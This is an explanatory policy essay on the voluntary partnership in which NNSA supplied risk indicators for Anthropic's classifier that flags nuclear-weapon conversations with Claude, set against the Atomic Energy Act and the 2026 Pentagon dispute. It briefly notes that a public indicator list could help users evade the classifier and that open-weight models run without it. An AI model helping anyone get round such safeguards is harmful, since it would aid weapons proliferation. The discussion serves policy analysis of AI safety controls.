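The White House had already linked the Act to the testing of AI models. In the October 2024 memorandum, Biden told the Energy Department to recommend any corrective action its evaluations showed to be necessary, including steps under the Act to "prevent unauthorized disclosure of restricted data or other classified information". The drafters evidently thought that testing a model might reveal a problem the Act covers.

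| | Atomic Energy Act | Anthropic and NNSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who draws the line | Congress defines the category and the Energy Department applies it | NNSA wrote the risk indicators; Anthropic built the classifier from them and runs it |
| What is controlled | Information, in any form | Conversations with Claude |
| Legal force | Federal law | Voluntary cooperation |
| Penalties | Up to life in prison | None in law for ignoring the indicators |
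| Appeal | Formal challenges, and proposals to declassify | No announced way to challenge an indicator |
| Who may see the criteria | The definition and general criteria are public; detailed guides are not | NNSA shared the list with Anthropic, not with the public |

The partnership most resembles the Act in that government specialists decide which nuclear knowledge is sensitive. They may also draw the line in similar places. The Department of Energy's rules presume that basic science and most civilian reactor technology are unclassified, and that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data. NNSA's indicators are likewise meant to allow questions about energy and medicine.

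Both systems also account for the danger of combining harmless facts. The government based its case against The Progressive on this danger, and the department's rules allow it to classify a compilation. Anthropic's classifier assesses a conversation rather than isolated facts, and the company's reviewers can examine many conversations together.

But the classifier flags worrying conversations, whereas the Act controls Restricted Data. If a user asks Claude for help with a nuclear bomb and Claude refuses, the conversation is worrying but contains no Restricted Data. Claude might also reveal Restricted Data to a student in a conversation that the classifier labels benign. Good results from the classifier would therefore not show that Claude complies with the Act, and a company could not use them as a legal defense.

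The criteria used under the Act are more public than the partnership's. Anyone can read the tests that the department applies, and the rule that officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. The department has also published a booklet, *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, to help people recognize documents that should have been marked as Restricted Data but were not. It describes itself as an "awareness tool" and not a classification guide.

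That booklet is probably the closest parallel to NNSA's risk indicators, since both list the signs of a sensitive subject without revealing the secrets. Its example suggests that NNSA could publish at least a general version of its list. But NNSA has a good reason to withhold the details: while the booklet's readers want to find sensitive material, some readers of a public list of indicators would use it to get past the classifier.

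Classification law also limits what NNSA can tell Anthropic. Department of Energy rules bar people with access to Restricted Data from confirming whether suspected secrets in the open literature are classified or accurate. A chatbot's answer might not count as open literature, but the same reasoning applies to grading that answer.

The main difference is that the partnership is voluntary. No law requires Anthropic to run the classifier, and NNSA cannot punish the company for switching it off. Scientific American and the centrifuge companies also complied with requests, but those requests came from an agency that could invoke a criminal statute. That statute also applies to Anthropic if Claude discloses Restricted Data, whatever the company has agreed with NNSA.

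A closer precedent predates the Act. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard began urging colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to withhold research on nuclear fission, fearing that Nazi Germany would use it. The first attempt failed because the scientists could not all agree. When they raised the matter with a government committee in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that they censor themselves, with no action by the government. By June the scientists had their own committee to review papers before publication. Journals would eventually print the withheld papers with their original dates so that authors did not lose credit.

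Quist thinks withholding these papers may have mattered a great deal. One contained a measurement that was important for building reactors. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to a material they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. But shortly after a Princeton physicist decided to withhold a paper on another route to a bomb, an American journal published a report from Berkeley with a clue to the same route, and Britain protested through its embassy. A Soviet expert also noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus were appearing in American journals and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

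## What does a voluntary partnership gain and risk when it handles sensitive knowledge?

Speed is still the best argument for a voluntary arrangement, as it was in 1940, when physicists held back their fission papers without needing Congress to act first. A law on nuclear knowledge in AI models would have to define a dangerous conversation before anyone had much experience of one. NNSA and Anthropic began testing in April 2024 without waiting for a definition, and had a classifier running on real conversations about sixteen months later.

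Each partner also supplied something the other would have struggled to get elsewhere. NNSA's specialists know which questions matter, but they don't see Claude's traffic and can't change how Claude works. Anthropic can do both, but its staff can't judge the answers. The company could have hired retired weapons scientists, but they would still have had to keep classified information secret. NNSA could have tested open-weight models on its own, but that would not have put a safeguard on a product the public uses.

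### Can other companies copy it?

A safeguard at one company protects much less if its competitors have nothing similar, because someone Claude refuses can ask another chatbot the same question. When Anthropic announced the classifier, it said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and hoped that "any AI developer" could use it as a blueprint for working with NNSA.

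Anthropic offered other developers its approach, but NNSA controls the list of risk indicators, so they would presumably have to get the list from the agency. After that, the work should take less effort than it did the first time. NNSA has to repeat the red teaming for each model, because models differ in the knowledge they contain. But the indicators should be largely reusable, because they mostly describe what users ask, and a bomb-maker would ask any chatbot much the same things.

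It is not clear whether another developer has built a classifier this way. The forum has a workstream on nuclear risks, so its members are at least discussing them.

The blueprint does not work for open-weight models. NNSA can download one and test it, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the classifier out.

### Trust, access and informality

Stephenson, who asked Anthropic to explain its risk model, also told Gault that such an arrangement puts a lot of trust in the people who decide what goes into a classifier. The public never sees those people or their list.

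Some of that secrecy is unavoidable, but the incentives are a reason to worry about it. NNSA loses nothing if it makes an indicator too broad. The people harmed are the students or engineers whose conversations are read by strangers, and they cannot find out why. Anthropic would notice a large number of false alarms, as it did when nuclear weapons were in the news, but it could easily miss a small, steady number. If an indicator is too narrow, Anthropic has no way to notice.

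Independent evaluators working inside Anthropic could check how often the classifier errs and what happens to flagged conversations. Anthropic's *Partnerships*, a list of the company's announcements, includes a September 2026 agreement with the consulting firm Accenture on independent evaluation of frontier AI. A reviewer would need a clearance and NNSA's cooperation to check whether the indicators are the right ones. Congressional staff or a panel of academics, all with clearances, could do this.

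Besides criticizing the quality of the testing, Khlaaf objects that the arrangement gives private firms access to sensitive national security data. This is less of a problem here than it sounds, because NNSA designed the exchange so that Anthropic would get only summary results and an unclassified list. Private contractors have also handled nuclear secrets since the Manhattan Project, and a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia, one of the three nuclear weapons laboratories.

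But unlike Honeywell, an AI company sells the public a product that learns from data, and a careless employee could let something sensitive into the training material. Her objection is therefore stronger where company staff work close to the secrets. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), for example, announced an agreement under which OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on the laboratories' use of its models for nuclear security.

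Zhang and Henderson object to the informality, which leaves small developers without a clear process. They want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises questions about nuclear secrets, and guidance on how developers should test for them. They would prioritize open-weight models, because nobody can recall one after release, and AI systems that can do scientific research on their own and might reconstruct secrets in the process.

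Starting with large companies, which make the most capable models, was easier for NNSA to defend in 2024 than it is now. After two years of testing models, the agency should be able to publish a procedure and a contact address without revealing anything about weapons. Biden's October 2024 memorandum would have had NNSA build something close to this, but that part may no longer apply. The informality has since spread beyond nuclear matters. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc".

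Zhang and Henderson also doubt that controlling information will work for much longer. They suggest that if ordinary people can get models able to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments may do better to concentrate on the steps that come after acquiring the knowledge. That would chiefly mean guarding plutonium and enriched uranium, as Phillips, then a student, urged in 1976.

### Tester and customer

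The Energy Department tests AI models for danger and also buys them. Its chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said the department first bought Claude in 2024 (Alder, 2026, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*). NNSA began testing Claude that same year.

OpenAI's relationship with Los Alamos shows that the two roles can overlap. The laboratory and the company first studied whether OpenAI's models could help someone create a biological weapon. Then, in January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, the laboratory's supercomputer, for researchers at all three weapons laboratories to share. OpenAI hoped the agreement would lead to more joint safety work, including on nuclear risks. NNSA planned to use Venado, once it was on a classified network, for work that included studying how plutonium ages.

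A model that reasons well about plutonium is useful on Venado but may be dangerous on the open internet. A laboratory that has come to depend on the model's supplier might hesitate to report a finding that could delay the supplier's next model.

Companies also have a motive to blur the roles. When Anthropic joined the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program to speed up science with AI, it offered researchers access to Claude and to a team of its engineers. The announcement mentioned the nuclear classifier alongside the rollout of Claude at the Livermore laboratory as past projects on which larger arrangements could build, so a safety project also served as a reference for a prospective customer.

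The companies also give the department resources. Eleven of them committed $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission's consortium in October 2026, including $200 million from OpenAI, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. On the same day, Anthropic announced $150 million over three years for the mission.

There is no evidence that a contract or a gift has changed a test result. NNSA has its own strong reason to want accurate results, since it would have to deal with the consequences if a model helped someone build a bomb. Its counterproliferation staff are also separate from the scientists who want better AI for their research. But the results are secret, so outsiders couldn't tell if the testing had become too lenient. Congress faced a more serious conflict of interest with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated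 its safety, and split up the agency in 1974. A smaller remedy would do here, such as having the testers report to someone who doesn't buy AI.

### The break of 2026

The two roles came into conflict when a different customer, the Pentagon, fell out with Anthropic and the dispute spread to the whole government, including NNSA. The conflict did not arise because a grateful customer had been lenient with its supplier.

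In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It used Claude widely, even on classified networks, and wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson replied that the department did not want to do either, so the argument was largely about whether a supplier may set such limits at all.

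Nuclear weapons also came up in these talks, but the subject was missile defense, a very different issue from the work with NNSA. A defense official told reporters that at a meeting in January 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to the official, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense.

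The Pentagon set a deadline of Friday, February 27. About an hour before it expired, President Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). He gave agencies six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had applied only to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban might have covered Amazon Web Services, whose cloud Anthropic had used to bring Claude into a Top Secret environment. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, canceled its agreement with Anthropic the same day. The Pentagon made the designation official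 on March 5.

Trump's order put the nuclear work in doubt. In the first week of March, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026), who writes for a trade newsletter on the nuclear weapons complex, that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". Salem's article, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, said the feud might affect the classifier.

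Trump's post and the spokesperson's statement should have made an exception for safety testing, but neither did. An agency that tests Claude to find out what a terrorist could learn from it isn't relying on Claude for anything, and the public would keep using the model whether NNSA tested it or not. If officials believed that Anthropic's products threatened national security, they had even more reason to keep testing them.

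Anthropic sued, and on March 26 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked both the designation and the president's order. Her injunction (Lin, 2026) restored the situation as it stood on February 27, before the order. Agencies could still do anything that was lawful then, so NNSA could keep working with Anthropic or stop for its own reasons.

Lin gave her final ruling on August 27, the day a six-month phase-out would have ended. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it and denied the company a fair process before punishing it. Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals* noted that she ruled against Anthropic on one point, its claims against agencies that had taken only tentative steps.

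The dispute continued after Lin's ruling. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, Alder explained, and the ruling dealt with only one of them. Anthropic challenged the other designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In early September the commerce secretary said that the company and the government were "in tune together", but a day later a senior Pentagon official posted that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk. The legal fight was continuing in late October, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026).

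The finding of retaliation is worrying for voluntary safety work because NNSA's testing depends on companies handing over their models and being frank about them. A company that has watched the government punish a competitor for speaking up may reasonably wonder what officials would do with a bad test result. Simona Grossi, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, similarly told Alder that business partners might avoid the company for fear of becoming the next target.

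Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even though it had a classified safety partnership, a large military contract and laboratories as customers. This is also evidence against the suspicion that working with the government makes a company compliant.

### Where the NNSA work stands

The March statement about the review is the latest known official comment on the partnership, and it doesn't make clear whether NNSA is still testing Claude. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described the work as current, but the card dates from the month of the break and doesn't cover what happened afterward.

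Relations with the rest of the civilian government have recovered. Over the summer Zimmer told FedScoop that Claude was one of the AI products "everybody wants" at the Energy Department. In October GSA signed a new agreement with a 40% discount. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that Claude use across federal civilian agencies grew about twentyfold in a year. These deals are weak evidence that the testing survived, because a subscription for office work needs no classified network or weapons specialists. Still, it would be odd for a department that buys Claude for its staff and accepts Anthropic's money for science to forbid NNSA to test the model.

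If the partnership ended, Anthropic could keep using the classifier, which runs on its own systems, but it would lose the people at NNSA who can update the indicators and correct the labels. The effect would be hard to notice at first, because the classifier would still catch the questions that worried specialists in 2025 while gradually getting worse at recognizing newer ones.

The dispute over the Pentagon's designation is separate from one over export controls in the summer of 2026. The Commerce Department had placed export controls on two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on July 1 that the department was lifting them. That decision did not remove the Pentagon's designation, and it provides no information about the work with NNSA.
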